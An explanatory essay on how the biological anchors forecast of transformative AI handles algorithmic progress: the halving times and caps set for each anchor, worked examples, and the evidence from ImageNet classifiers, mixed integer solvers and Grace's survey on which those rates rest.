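# Algorithmic progress as falling compute requirements in the biological anchors forecast of transformative AI

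## What is the biological anchors forecast, and where does algorithmic progress enter it?

The biological anchors forecast estimates when somebody will be able to afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI whose effect on the world is at least as profound as that of the Industrial Revolution. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that funds work on risks from AI, set out the model in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). The anchors are six hypotheses about how much computation the training would take, each based on a biological quantity, such as the computing power of the human brain or the size of the human genome.

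### The question

Cotra asks in which year some AI project could first afford the computation to train a *transformative model*, which is a narrower question than when transformative AI will arrive. A transformative model is a single trained model that would have an effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution if many copies of it worked across the economy. In Filan's interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she described this effect as economic growth running ten times faster, so that the world economy doubled every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five or so.

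The forecast uses the date when training a transformative model becomes affordable as a proxy for the date when transformative AI arrives. Cotra told Filan that this proxy could be wrong in either direction. Transformative AI could come sooner if a collection of cheaper, specialised programs had the same effect before any single model could, or later if the funding and hardware were available but the training data were not.

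Forecasts of this kind date back to the 1990s, when writers such as Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power, tracked the falling price of computers, and expected human-level AI once hardware matching the brain cost a thousand or ten thousand dollars. Cotra thinks they left out the larger expense, which is finding the program to run on that hardware. Machine learning finds it through *training*, which Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, describes as a massive amount of trial and error in which a neural network attempts many examples and its internal settings, or parameters, shift slightly towards the right answer after each one.

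Researchers count this work in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, such as an addition or a multiplication. A simple neural network does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter each time it runs, so a network with a million parameters uses about two million FLOP. Training repeats this an enormous number of times. The most compute-intensive training run of 2019, for the StarCraft-playing program AlphaStar, took about 10²³ FLOP (a one followed by 23 zeros) and cost around $1 million by Cotra's estimate. Numbers this large are easier to compare in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP is three orders of magnitude, or a thousand times, larger than AlphaStar's.

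### Four components and six anchors

The biological anchors forecast depends on four quantities. The first is the compute requirement, the FLOP needed to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020. The second is algorithmic progress, the fall in that requirement as software improves. The third is hardware prices, which determine how many FLOP a dollar buys. The fourth is willingness to spend, which determines how many dollars a project would put into one training run.

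Cotra projected hardware and spending from existing trends. Hadshar reports in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* that Cotra expected the most expensive training run of 2025 to cost about $1 billion. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in machine learning, summarises the rest of the projection in its guide to the forecast. Spending then doubles about every two years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy, while the price of computation halves about every two and a half years and levels off after falling by six orders of magnitude.

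The compute requirement was much harder to estimate, since nobody had trained a transformative model, so Cotra used biological anchors such as the human brain. Her central estimate for the brain was about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and she guessed that a transformative model built with 2020 methods would need about ten times that to run. The compute needed for training also depends on what she calls the *effective horizon length*, which is how long a model has to act before anybody can tell whether it did well. A model that predicts the next word of a text gets feedback immediately, while one that plays a ten-minute game of StarCraft may only get feedback at the end, when it wins or loses. In Cotra's formula, training compute rises in proportion to the horizon length.

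Her six anchors, with the median requirement for each and the probability she gave it, are as follows.

| Anchor | Hypothesis | Median requirement with 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes some multiple of what one human brain computes between birth and the age of 32. | 10²⁸ FLOP | 5% |
| Short-horizon neural network | A network somewhat larger than the brain learns from feedback that arrives within seconds or minutes. | 10³¹ FLOP | 20% |
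| Genome | A model with the brain's processing power has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, and each lesson takes a year or more. | 3 × 10³³ FLOP | 10% |
| Medium-horizon neural network | A network somewhat larger than the brain learns from feedback that arrives after hours or days. | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 30% |
| Long-horizon neural network | A network somewhat larger than the brain learns from feedback that arrives after weeks, months or years. | 10³⁸ FLOP | 15% |
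| Evolution | Training takes as much computation as all animal nervous systems have performed since the first neurons. | 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% |

The remaining 10% is for the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low. (Accounts of the forecast differ slightly on these figures. Epoch AI, for instance, has the short- and long-horizon weights the other way round.)

Cotra says the weights are judgments. She treated the long-horizon anchor as a "naive default" because evolution seems to have selected for the ability to learn new skills quickly over generations lasting months or years, so perhaps training will need lessons of that length too. But she put most weight on the medium horizon because researchers may find ways around this, for example by having people reward good intermediate steps. The lifetime anchor gets little weight because its low end implies that a company could already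 have trained a transformative model for a modest sum, and none had. Cotra also removed or down-weighted amounts of compute that were already cheap, which raised the lifetime median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP.

The lowest and highest anchor medians are thirteen orders of magnitude apart. Cotra told Filan that the full distribution, which includes the uncertainty within each anchor, covers about 22. One or two doublings of software efficiency are small compared with that range, but the doublings add up over several decades.

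### Where better algorithms come in

Every requirement in the table is dated 2020 because it depends on how far human-designed software falls short of the brain, and that gap changes over time. The brain's own computation stays the same, so an estimate made in 1980 would have started from the same brain but needed a far larger allowance for bad algorithms. Cotra's figures describe 2020, though they also allow for training methods that researchers could have worked out with roughly two to five years of effort. To estimate the requirements for 2040, she needed a rule for how they change over time.

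Her rule uses a halving time, the time in which the compute requirement falls by half. If R is the requirement in 2020 and h the halving time in years, then after t years the requirement is

R × 2^(−t/h).

If the requirement starts at 10³⁴ FLOP and halves every two years, it falls to 5 × 10³³ after two years and 2.5 × 10³³ after four. After twenty years it has halved ten times, a reduction by a factor of 1,024, or about three orders of magnitude. If it instead fell threefold every year, it would halve about every 7.6 months and drop by three orders of magnitude in a little over six years.

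Better hardware and better algorithms both make training cheaper, hardware by providing more FLOP per dollar and algorithms by reducing the number of FLOP required. The model can be drawn as two lines on a chart of FLOP by year, with a logarithmic FLOP axis so that steady exponential change appears as a straight line. One line shows the affordable FLOP, which is dollars multiplied by FLOP per dollar and rises over time, and the other shows the FLOP required, which falls. The training run becomes affordable in the year the lines meet.

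Suppose, for illustration, that in 2025 the largest affordable training run is 10²⁷ FLOP and the requirement is 10³⁴ FLOP, a gap of seven orders of magnitude. Suppose also that spending doubles every two years, hardware prices halve every two and a half years, and the requirement halves every two years, with no ceiling on any of these trends.

| Year | Affordable compute (FLOP) | Required compute (FLOP) |
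|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 10²⁷ | 10³⁴ |
| 2030 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 2 × 10³³ |
| 2035 | 5 × 10²⁹ | 3 × 10³² |
| 2040 | 1 × 10³¹ | 6 × 10³¹ |
| 2045 | 3 × 10³² | 1 × 10³¹ |

The lines cross late in 2041. Growth in spending closes about 0.15 orders of magnitude of the gap each year, hardware improvements close 0.12, and algorithmic progress closes another 0.15. Without algorithmic progress, the lines would cross in about 2051. The ceiling on spending would delay the crossing further.

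Cotra's own calculation differs from this sketch in using a probability distribution for the compute requirement, while keeping a single line for the affordable amount. On the chart, the distribution is a broad band that moves down as algorithms improve. The probability that a transformative model is affordable by a given year is the share of the distribution that lies below the line in that year.

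Many later writers hold the requirement at its base-year level and count better algorithms as extra training compute, which is equivalent to lowering the requirement. *Effective compute* is physical training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms since the base year. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP whose algorithms are ten times as efficient as those of 2020 has an effective compute of 10²⁷ FLOP in 2020 terms. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on the forecast, physical compute grows 3.6 times in a year and efficiency 3.0 times, so effective compute grows about 10.7 times (the factors are rounded). *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) sets an effective-compute requirement for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers.

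For a single requirement, the crossing year is the same whether algorithmic progress is counted as a lower compute requirement or as more effective compute. Cotra had a reason to count it as a lower requirement, however, because she gave different anchors different rates of improvement. A FLOP in 2040 would therefore be worth a different amount of 2020 compute under the lifetime anchor than under the evolution anchor, so no single figure for effective compute would work for both.

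The halving times leave out one kind of software progress. Cotra expected researchers to get better at replacing long-horizon training with short-horizon training, and thought it more plausible that they would bring horizons down to a few minutes by 2030 or 2040 than in 2020. The model keeps the weights on its anchors fixed, but she noted that a more accurate version would shift probability from the long-horizon anchor towards the short-horizon one over time. Because the medians of those two anchors are seven orders of magnitude apart, even a modest shift could matter as much as many years of halving compute requirements.

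### The 2020 result

With Cotra's preferred inputs, the model gives a 10% probability that the compute for a transformative model is affordable by 2031, 50% by 2052, and about 78% by 2100. Cotra gives a 10% probability that the requirement is higher than the evolution anchor, and assumes that transformative AI does not arrive this century in that case, which caps the forecast at 90%. The remaining gap of about 12 percentage points comes from cases in which one of the anchors is right but the compute it requires is still unaffordable in 2100.

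The calculation produced the 2052 median, but Cotra's own median for the arrival of transformative AI was 2050, a round number she chose to avoid suggesting too much precision. Hadshar records that she moved it to 2040 in August 2022. When Cotra posted the draft for comment in September 2020, she wrote in *Draft report on AI timelines* that most of her work had gone into the framework's structure and that the particular estimates were "very much in flux".

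Some of Cotra's estimates were more provisional than others. Her colleague Joe Carlsmith had investigated the brain's computing power separately. The 2020 requirement fills most of her pages, and she discusses horizon length, which she named as her biggest source of uncertainty, at length. But in a passage that Astral Codex Ten reprints, Cotra says she had done "very little research" into trends in algorithmic progress and had spent less time thinking about it than about any of the other three components. She assumed that it would halve the compute requirement every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor, with a cap on the total gain. The retrospective mostly blames her treatment of algorithmic progress for the forecast's late date.

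## How does the model turn better algorithms into lower compute requirements?

Cotra gave each anchor two numbers for algorithmic progress, a halving time and a cap. The cap is the largest total reduction in the compute requirement that the forecast allows for that anchor by 2100. With R₂₀₂₀ for the 2020 requirement and h for the halving time, the requirement in year t follows the halving rule

R(t) = R₂₀₂₀ / 2^((t − 2020)/h)

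until the reduction reaches the cap. With a cap of C orders of magnitude, the requirement then stays at R₂₀₂₀ / 10^C for the rest of the century.

Her settings are below. The last column gives the year in which the formula, applied from 2020, reaches the cap. It is derived from the other columns and does not appear in her report.

| Anchor | 2020 median (FLOP) | Halving time | Cap | 2100 median (FLOP) | Formula reaches cap in about |
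|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 3.5 years | 2 OOM | 10²⁶ | 2043 |
| Short horizon | 10³¹ | 3 years | 2 OOM | 3 × 10²⁹ | 2040 |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 3 years | 3 OOM | 3 × 10³⁰ | 2050 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 years | 3 OOM | 3 × 10³¹ | 2040 |
| Long horizon | 10³⁸ | 2 years | 4 OOM | 10³⁴ | 2047 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2 years | 5 OOM | 10³⁶ | 2053 |

Compute requirements fall fastest and furthest under the anchors that start with the largest requirements. In a passage that Hadshar quotes, Cotra explains that she did not use a single figure for all six anchors because anyone who thinks the requirement is already very low, as under the lifetime anchor, should also expect further reductions to be harder to find and smaller in total.

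The model caps how far each compute requirement can fall. If a requirement halved every two years from 2020 to 2100, it would go through forty halvings, a reduction of about a trillionfold, but the cap for the medium-horizon anchor is a thousandfold. By 2100, the cap alone determines how far each requirement has fallen, and the halving time only affects how early the reduction comes.

The short-horizon row of the table looks wrong. The requirement falls from 10³¹ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, only about 1.5 orders of magnitude, although the formula reaches its cap of two orders of magnitude by 2040. Rounding is the most likely explanation. The three neural network anchors differ only in horizon length, with medians of about 32 seconds, 8.8 hours and one year, each roughly a thousand times the one before. Training compute rises in proportion to the horizon, so the three requirements should also be about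 a thousandfold apart. The medium-horizon figure of 3 × 10³⁴ therefore implies a short-horizon median of 3 × 10³¹ and a long-horizon median of 3 × 10³⁷. Two orders of magnitude below 3 × 10³¹ is 3 × 10²⁹, which matches the table.

On a logarithmic scale, 3 × 10³¹ lies about midway between 10³¹ and 10³², so it can round either way. This probably also explains why Epoch AI gives 10³² for the short horizon and 10³⁷ for the long one. Epoch AI also rounds the genome median down, to 10³³. A factor of ten matters here because it equals ten years of algorithmic progress at the short-horizon rate, or between six and seven years at the long-horizon rate.

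### The medium-horizon anchor in 2030 and 2040

The medium-horizon anchor, which carries the most weight in the forecast, starts with a requirement of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP that halves every two years. By 2030 the requirement has halved five times, a 32-fold reduction to about 9 × 10³² FLOP. Ten halvings by 2040 would reduce it 1,024-fold, but the model caps the reduction at 1,000-fold, so the requirement stays at 3 × 10³¹ FLOP from then through 2100.

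The halvings may begin in 2025 rather than 2020. Cotra projected her trends from 2025, and Hadshar accordingly describes the halving time as an input for the years 2025 to 2100. The forecast's public spreadsheet has a separate entry for how far each anchor's requirement has already moved by 2025. If that entry is zero, the medium-horizon requirement is still 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP in 2025, drops to about 5 × 10³³ in 2030 and 2 × 10³² in 2040, and reaches the same cap in 2045. The requirement reaches each of these levels five years later than it would with a 2020 start.

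The forecast models algorithmic progress as a logistic curve in log space, because it is not very believable that progress would continue at full speed until 2040 and then stop abruptly. A logistic curve is shaped like a stretched S, climbing steadily through the middle and flattening as it nears a ceiling. "In log space" means that the curve's height is the number of orders of magnitude by which the compute requirement has fallen, so when the curve climbs steadily, the requirement halves at regular intervals.

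One simple curve of this kind uses the upper half of the S. If s is the number of years since 2020 and k = 0.301/h is the initial rate in orders of magnitude per year (0.301 being the base-ten logarithm of two), the total reduction in orders of magnitude is

C × [2 / (1 + e^(−2ks/C)) − 1].

When s is small, the reduction is very nearly ks, as in the simple formula. As s grows, the bracket approaches one and the reduction approaches C. For the medium-horizon anchor, the two versions compare as follows.

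| Year | Requirement with a sudden stop (FLOP) | Requirement with this smooth curve (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3 × 10³⁴ | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| 2030 | 9 × 10³² | 1 × 10³³ |
| 2040 | 3 × 10³¹ | 2 × 10³² |
| 2050 | 3 × 10³¹ | 6 × 10³¹ |
| 2060 | 3 × 10³¹ | 4 × 10³¹ |
| 2100 | 3 × 10³¹ | 3 × 10³¹ |

The two are close in 2030 and identical in 2100, but in 2040 they differ by a factor of about five. The gap depends on how sharply the curve bends. If the efficiency gain itself follows a logistic curve, rather than its logarithm, progress stays at the full rate for longer and the requirement in 2040 is about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. A smooth cap therefore slows progress well before the requirement gets near its floor, and the stated halving time is strictly accurate only for the early years.

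### What a halving consists of

For the neural network and genome anchors, Cotra calculated the 2020 requirement as a product:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α.

Here F is the computation the model performs per second of experience, H is the horizon length in seconds, and P is the number of parameters. K and α are constants that convert P into the number of lessons needed. In one worked example about training a model to learn new video games as quickly as a person, she sets α at 0.8.

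Algorithmic progress could reduce any factor in this product. Researchers might find an architecture that does the same work with fewer parameters, or a training method that needs fewer lessons. A smaller model reduces training compute in two ways, because it takes less compute to run and also needs fewer lessons. If F and P both fall tenfold and α is 0.8, training compute falls by a factor of 10^1.8, or about 63. At the same α, a model only about a third smaller needs half the training compute.

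The forecast divides total training compute by one number that depends on the year and the anchor, whichever kind of algorithmic improvement produced the saving. This means nobody has to predict which kind will come next. A single divisor is also the only option for the lifetime and evolution anchors, which give total training compute directly and make no assumption about model size.

The model divides every compute requirement within an anchor by the same factor. An improvement to K would have this effect, since it saves the same share of compute for a model of any size, but a reduction in α would save a larger share on larger models.

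### From shifted distributions to a probability

The medians in the table are the midpoints of wide distributions. The medium-horizon anchor, for example, covers horizon lengths from 17 minutes to about 1.7 weeks, with each tenfold step in that range equally likely. That range alone makes the distribution three orders of magnitude wide, and uncertainty about the brain's computing power and the number of lessons widens it further.

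On a logarithmic scale, algorithmic progress moves each anchor's distribution to the left without changing its shape. Dividing every compute requirement by 32 subtracts about 1.5 from its base-10 logarithm, so the low end, the median and the high end all fall by about 1.5 orders of magnitude. The forecaster's uncertainty therefore doesn't narrow, and a range that spans a factor of a million in 2020 is just as wide in 2040.

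Cotra ruled out requirements below 10²³ FLOP, roughly the size of the AlphaStar run, because that much compute was already cheap and had not produced a transformative model. She also reduced the probability of requirements between 10²³ and 10²⁷ FLOP, with smaller reductions for higher requirements, and left anything above that range unchanged. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's original distribution and 10% of the short-horizon one. When algorithmic progress later shifts the lifetime distribution down by two orders of magnitude, its lower edge moves from 10²³ to 10²¹ FLOP. This is consistent with the original correction, because 10²¹ FLOP with algorithms a hundred times better is equivalent to 10²³ FLOP in 2020. However, the shift does not account for larger training runs after 2020 that also failed to produce a transformative model, so anyone rerunning the forecast would have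 to make the correction again.

The compute requirements of the six anchors do not all fall by the same amount, so the combined distribution changes shape. By 2100 the evolution median has fallen by five orders of magnitude and the lifetime median by two, which narrows the gap between them from thirteen orders of magnitude to ten.

The probability for a given year is the share of these shifted distributions that a project could afford. Let A(t) be the affordable compute in year t, Gᵢ(t) the factor by which anchor i's requirement has fallen, wᵢ the anchor's weight, and Dᵢ(x) the probability under that anchor that the 2020 requirement is below x. The probability that a transformative model is affordable is then

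P(t) = the sum over all six anchors of wᵢ × Dᵢ(A(t) × Gᵢ(t)).

Counting Gᵢ as extra effective compute, instead of a lower requirement, leaves the 2020 distribution where it was, which makes examples easier.

Suppose that a project can afford 10³¹ FLOP in 2040. Under the simple formula from 2020, algorithms have improved about 50-fold for the lifetime anchor, so the run is equivalent to 5 × 10³² FLOP in 2020 terms. This is far above the lifetime median of 10²⁸, so nearly all of the anchor's 5% weight counts towards the forecast. For the medium-horizon anchor, the run is equivalent to 10³⁴ FLOP, slightly below the median of 3 × 10³⁴. The chance of success under that anchor is a bit less than even, so it contributes somewhat under half of its 30% weight. For the long-horizon anchor, the run is also equivalent to about 10³⁴ FLOP, but this is four orders of magnitude below the median, so the anchor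 contributes little.

The rate of algorithmic progress matters most for anchors in the middle position. Doubling or halving Gᵢ for the lifetime anchor in 2040 would hardly affect the total, because the requirement is almost certainly affordable either way.

### One number for an uncertain rate

The model gives the 2020 compute requirement a distribution about 22 orders of magnitude wide, but it uses a single number for each halving time and each cap. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in a critique quoted by Astral Codex Ten that the forecast is overconfident because it treats core variables, including algorithmic efficiency, as "static singular values rather than distributions that change over time".

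The objection is strong because the effect of an error in the halving time grows every year. If halving times of one, two and four years are equally plausible for an anchor with no cap, the requirement falls by 3.0, 1.5 or 0.75 orders of magnitude after ten years, and by 6.0, 3.0 or 1.5 after twenty. The gap between the fastest and slowest cases therefore doubles from 2.25 orders of magnitude to 4.5. A distribution that included this uncertainty would widen over time as it moved toward lower compute requirements, but Cotra's distribution for each anchor keeps the same width.

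With a cap of three orders of magnitude, the same three halving times reduce compute requirements by 3.0, 3.0 and 1.5 orders of magnitude after twenty years. Fast progress reaches the cap sooner but cannot go past it, while slow progress still leaves requirements much higher. Replacing the single halving time with a distribution while keeping a fixed cap would therefore mostly add probability of later dates in the long run, although it would also add some chance of very early ones. To include the possibility that software improves much more than expected, a forecaster would need a distribution for the cap as well.

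Cotra acknowledged the uncertainty by publishing conservative and aggressive versions of the forecast alongside her best guess. The spreadsheet also lets readers enter their own halving time and cap for each anchor. These scenarios show how the forecast changes with different numbers, but they do not include estimates of how likely those numbers are, and the headline probabilities do not account for the uncertainty.

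A single rate also leaves out how unevenly improvements arrive. In the 2022 forecasting tournament that Hadshar analyses, some participants expected efficiency in image recognition to rise more slowly because past gains had been "lumpy", with long gaps between them. An average rate may describe such progress well enough over several decades and many separate improvements, but it does not cover a discovery without which no amount of compute would have been enough.

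### Breakthroughs

Cotra separates two types of algorithmic progress. *Incremental* progress is the fairly steady gain from small improvements to architectures and learning algorithms, and Cotra represents it with halving times. *Breakthrough* progress makes it feasible to train a transformative model when doing so was previously impossible or prohibitively expensive. A halving time cannot represent this kind of progress, because there is no finite starting requirement to halve.

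The forecast accounts for missing breakthroughs by assigning a 10% probability to every anchor being too low. In that case, none of the six approaches would have worked with 2020 methods in any form, even for a project with all the data and training environments it needed. The project would still lack an idea that compute could not replace, or could replace only with more compute than rerunning evolution would take.

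The spreadsheet has two entries for this probability, one for 2025 and one for 2100. A lower entry for 2100 represents the chance that somebody makes the missing breakthrough between those years. If the probability falls from 10% to 4%, for instance, six percentage points move to the anchors by 2100, and they count toward the forecast once the corresponding compute is affordable. If it stays at 10%, the forecast remains capped at 90%.

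This covers breakthroughs that make an impossible project possible, but not those that suddenly make a feasible project need much less compute. The genome anchor shows how large such a jump could be. Its model has about 750 million parameters, while an ordinary neural network with the same processing power would have hundreds of trillions. Cotra doubted that researchers could design such a model within a few years of 2020. They would need to either understand how the genome codes for the brain or find an equally compact scheme.

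Suppose the long-horizon anchor is right until 2040, when researchers make a discovery that cuts the compute requirement to the genome anchor's level. In 2020 terms, the requirement would fall from 10³⁸ to 3 × 10³³ FLOP, or about 4.5 orders of magnitude, which is more than the model's cap on algorithmic progress for the long-horizon anchor. The forecast cannot represent this because the weights on the anchors stay fixed. It gives the genome anchor a 10% probability of being right from the start, and adds nothing for the chance that a later discovery makes it right.

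Astral Codex Ten describes a broader version of this worry. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and prominent critic of the forecast, expected a paradigm change that would not count as algorithmic progress, much as gradual improvements to the vehicles of 1900 would not have produced an aeroplane. The 2026 retrospective finds no such change so far. The nearest candidate is the move around 2024 to models that use more computation when answering a problem. That computation happens after training, so it is not part of the quantity that the halving times describe.

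## What evidence did the 2020 halving times rest on?

Cotra set her halving times after looking at two series of measurements and hearing a colleague summarise an older survey. She took both series from *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, then researchers at OpenAI. One tracks image classifiers over seven years, and the other commercial optimisation software over about two decades.

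### Image classifiers from 2012 to 2019

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet performed so well on ImageNet that it set off the modern wave of interest in deep learning. Researchers usually report progress on ImageNet as higher accuracy, which combines the effects of better methods and larger training runs. Hernandez and Brown instead held accuracy fixed and measured how much compute later models needed to match AlexNet. Their target was 79.1% "top-5" accuracy, meaning the correct label is among the model's five best guesses for 79.1% of the photographs.

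Hernandez and Brown trained open-source versions of later models from scratch and recorded how many passes through the data each one needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. Training compute is the number of passes, times the number of images in a pass (about 1.28 million), times the FLOP per image. AlexNet took 90 passes at 0.77 billion FLOP per image. EfficientNet-b0, released in 2019, took 4 passes at 0.39 billion. The number of images cancels out, so AlexNet needed (90 × 0.77) / (4 × 0.39), or about 44, times as much compute as EfficientNet-b0.

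Hernandez and Brown compared sixteen models, but the trend rests on the six that needed less compute than anything before them.

| Model | Year | Saving from fewer passes | Saving from cheaper passes | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 2017 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
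| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

A 44-fold saving is about five and a half halvings of the compute requirement. Over seven years, that is one halving every 15 or 16 months, and Hernandez and Brown report 16 months. Moore's law at its original rate would have made hardware 11 times more efficient over the same period.

The six points are unevenly spaced, with none between 2014 and 2017. Some well-known models from those years were more accurate than AlexNet at the end of training but did not reduce the compute needed to match it. Two of the sixteen models, VGG-11 and a wide version of ResNet-50, needed more compute than AlexNet to reach AlexNet's accuracy.

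The 44-fold reduction in compute also depends on how long AlexNet was trained. AlexNet reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data and gained only 0.3 points in the rest. If its designers had stopped at 62, the measured reduction would have been 30-fold, and the halving time only about two months longer.

The training schedule matters more, because Hernandez and Brown smoothed the rate at which the later models' training steps shrink, which often raised measured efficiency by two to four times. The EfficientNet result came from that model's own developers, one of whom ran an extra experiment for the comparison. If the 44-fold gain were too high by a factor of two, the halving time would be about 19 months, and if it were too high by a factor of four, about two years. Hernandez and Brown also did little to tune the later models for reaching AlexNet's accuracy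 quickly, which makes the measured gain too low. Six data points cannot determine the rate very precisely. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* later used about a hundred vision models and estimated a halving time of nine months, with a 95% interval from 4 to 25 months.

### How far the ImageNet result generalises

Hernandez and Brown looked for the same pattern at a higher accuracy and on other tasks. The compute needed to match ResNet-50, a 2015 model with 92.9% top-5 accuracy, fell tenfold in about four years, a halving time of 17 months. They had worried that the rate would depend heavily on the accuracy they chose, and were surprised that this halving time was so close to the one at the lower accuracy.

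The compute required for machine translation fell much faster. A 2014 system called Seq2Seq took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train. The Transformer, the 2017 architecture behind today's language models, matched it on English-to-French translation about a fifth of the way through a run of 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. It therefore needed 61 times less compute three years later, which is a halving every six months. The training compute required for Go fell eightfold in roughly a year, and the requirement for the video game Dota 2 fell fivefold in two months. Hernandez and Brown warned against comparing the Go and Dota 2 results with the ImageNet trend, because each was mostly the work of a single research group over a short period.

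They studied only tasks that had attracted heavy investment and on which researchers already agreed that progress had been large. They expected similar rates of progress on other tasks of that kind, but thought the same techniques might bring only small gains on tasks without those features, such as certain kinds of reasoning. They called generalisation "a highly interesting open question" and declined to predict whether the trends would continue.

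They also thought their method understated progress, because it measures savings only after some model has reached the target. AlexNet did something no earlier system could do, so the factor of 44 excludes whatever compute it saved compared with scaling up its predecessors. For Go, they guessed that scaling up an older game-playing method to the level of AlphaGo, DeepMind's 2016 program, could easily have taken a thousand times as much compute.

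### Solving mixed integer programs

The second series is older and covers solvers for mixed integer programs rather than neural networks. A mixed integer program is a planning problem in which some quantities must be whole numbers. For example, the UK's National Coal Board used an early solver to decide which mines to close, and each mine's status, open or shut, can be written as 1 or 0. Companies have paid for faster solvers for decades, so commercial releases can be compared over a long period.

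The data come from Robert Bixby's *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (2012). In late 2007 Bixby ran twelve released versions of the CPLEX solver, the first from 1991, on the same 1,892 real-world problems using identical machines. He counted any run that had not finished after 30,000 seconds, a little over eight hours, as taking 30,000 seconds. He averaged the speedup from each version to the next, then multiplied the averages to get a total speedup of more than 29,000-fold.

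Gurobi, a rival solver, started in 2009 at about the speed of the last CPLEX version in the test, and was 16.2 times faster by 2012. The combined gain is about 470,000-fold, or nearly 19 doublings in 21 years, which gives the 13-month halving time. (Cotra dates the series from 1996 to 2017, which cannot be right for data published in 2012. That period is also 21 years, so the rate is unaffected.) *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites an estimated 780,000-fold gain from 1991 to 2015, or a halving about every 15 months.

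Hernandez and Brown describe this trend as surprisingly consistent, and it is over two decades, but progress was much less even from one release to the next. One version in 1998 was more than ten times faster than the one before, which equals nearly four years of progress at the average rate. Bixby explains that academics had spent some thirty years developing techniques that commercial solvers had hardly used, and that the CPLEX team then set out to add as many of them as possible at once.

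Bixby reports that solvers for ordinary linear programs, where fractions are allowed, improved about 3,300-fold between 1988 and 2004, a halving time of about 16 months. The standard algorithms then hardly improved until at least 2012. A trend fitted to the 16 years of good data up to 2004 would therefore have greatly overestimated progress over the next eight years.

The results may also reflect selection. Bixby was chief executive of Gurobi when he published them, and Hernandez and Brown point out that he had an incentive to show large gains. They add that they knew of no related field with greater measured progress over the period. But the time limit made the early solvers look faster than they were, because they would have hit it more often, so the true speedup on these problems was probably larger.

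### Grace's survey of six fields

Cotra knew of only one other attempt to quantify algorithmic progress, Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013). Grace wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, and collected whatever data she could find on six areas of research.

| Field | What Grace found |
|---|---|
| Logical satisfiability (SAT): finding true-or-false values that make a formula true | Solvers in competitions improved by 5–15% a year |
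| Chess and Go | Chess programs gained about 50 rating points a year and Go programs about one handicap stone, with roughly half of each gain due to hardware |
| Factoring large numbers | The record grew by about 5.5 digits a year, with an unclear contribution from algorithms |
| Physics simulations | Software contributed about as much as hardware, in examples probably chosen to show progress |
| Operations research | Mixed integer solvers doubled in speed about every year, while other problems improved less consistently |
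| Machine learning | Accuracy rose with steeply diminishing returns on many tasks |

She estimated that, overall, algorithms had contributed 50 to 100% as much as hardware. She advised treating many of the numbers as optimistic, because people tend to write about problems on which progress has been fast. For satisfiability, for example, surveys that picked their problems in retrospect showed much faster gains than the competitions did.

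Cotra decided not to examine the survey in detail. Grace had written most of it before the deep learning boom, and little of it concerned machine learning. Its results were also hard to convert into what Cotra needed, the compute required for a fixed task in successive years. For example, to convert a gain of 50 chess rating points into a halving time, one must also know how many points a doubling of compute adds.

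Cotra relied instead on Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had given Grace feedback on the survey. He thought its results were consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months. Cotra does not give his working, but a range of 18 to 36 months would follow if hardware doubles in efficiency every 18 months and algorithms contribute between half as much and the same amount. The faster end comes from the mixed integer solvers.

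The competition results for satisfiability fall outside this range. They show an improvement of 5–15% a year, which is a halving time of roughly five to fourteen years, slower than anything in Cotra's model. But they may understate progress in that field. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) describes a later experiment in which researchers ran new satisfiability solvers on old computers and solvers from about twenty years earlier on new ones. Both combinations solved a similar number of problems, so algorithms had helped about as much as hardware.

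Grace's survey is also not fully independent of the other evidence. Her main source for mixed integer solvers was a lecture in which Bixby reported the same CPLEX tests. The fast end of Christiano's range and the second series in Hernandez and Brown therefore rest largely on the same data.

### From 13–36 months to 2–3.5 years

Cotra started from these figures and tried to "shade them upward", towards slower progress. Her main reason was that researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but cannot yet do that for a transformative model. She did not calculate the size of the adjustment, and wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" in it. The table compares the evidence with her choices, ignoring the caps.

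| Evidence or assumption | Halving time | Reduction in one year | Reduction in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed integer programs | 13 months | 1.9x | 600x |
| ImageNet classifiers | 16 months | 1.7x | 180x |
| Medium-horizon, long-horizon and evolution anchors | 2 years | 1.4x | 32x |
| Short-horizon and genome anchors | 3 years | 1.3x | 10x |
| Lifetime anchor | 3.5 years | 1.2x | 7x |

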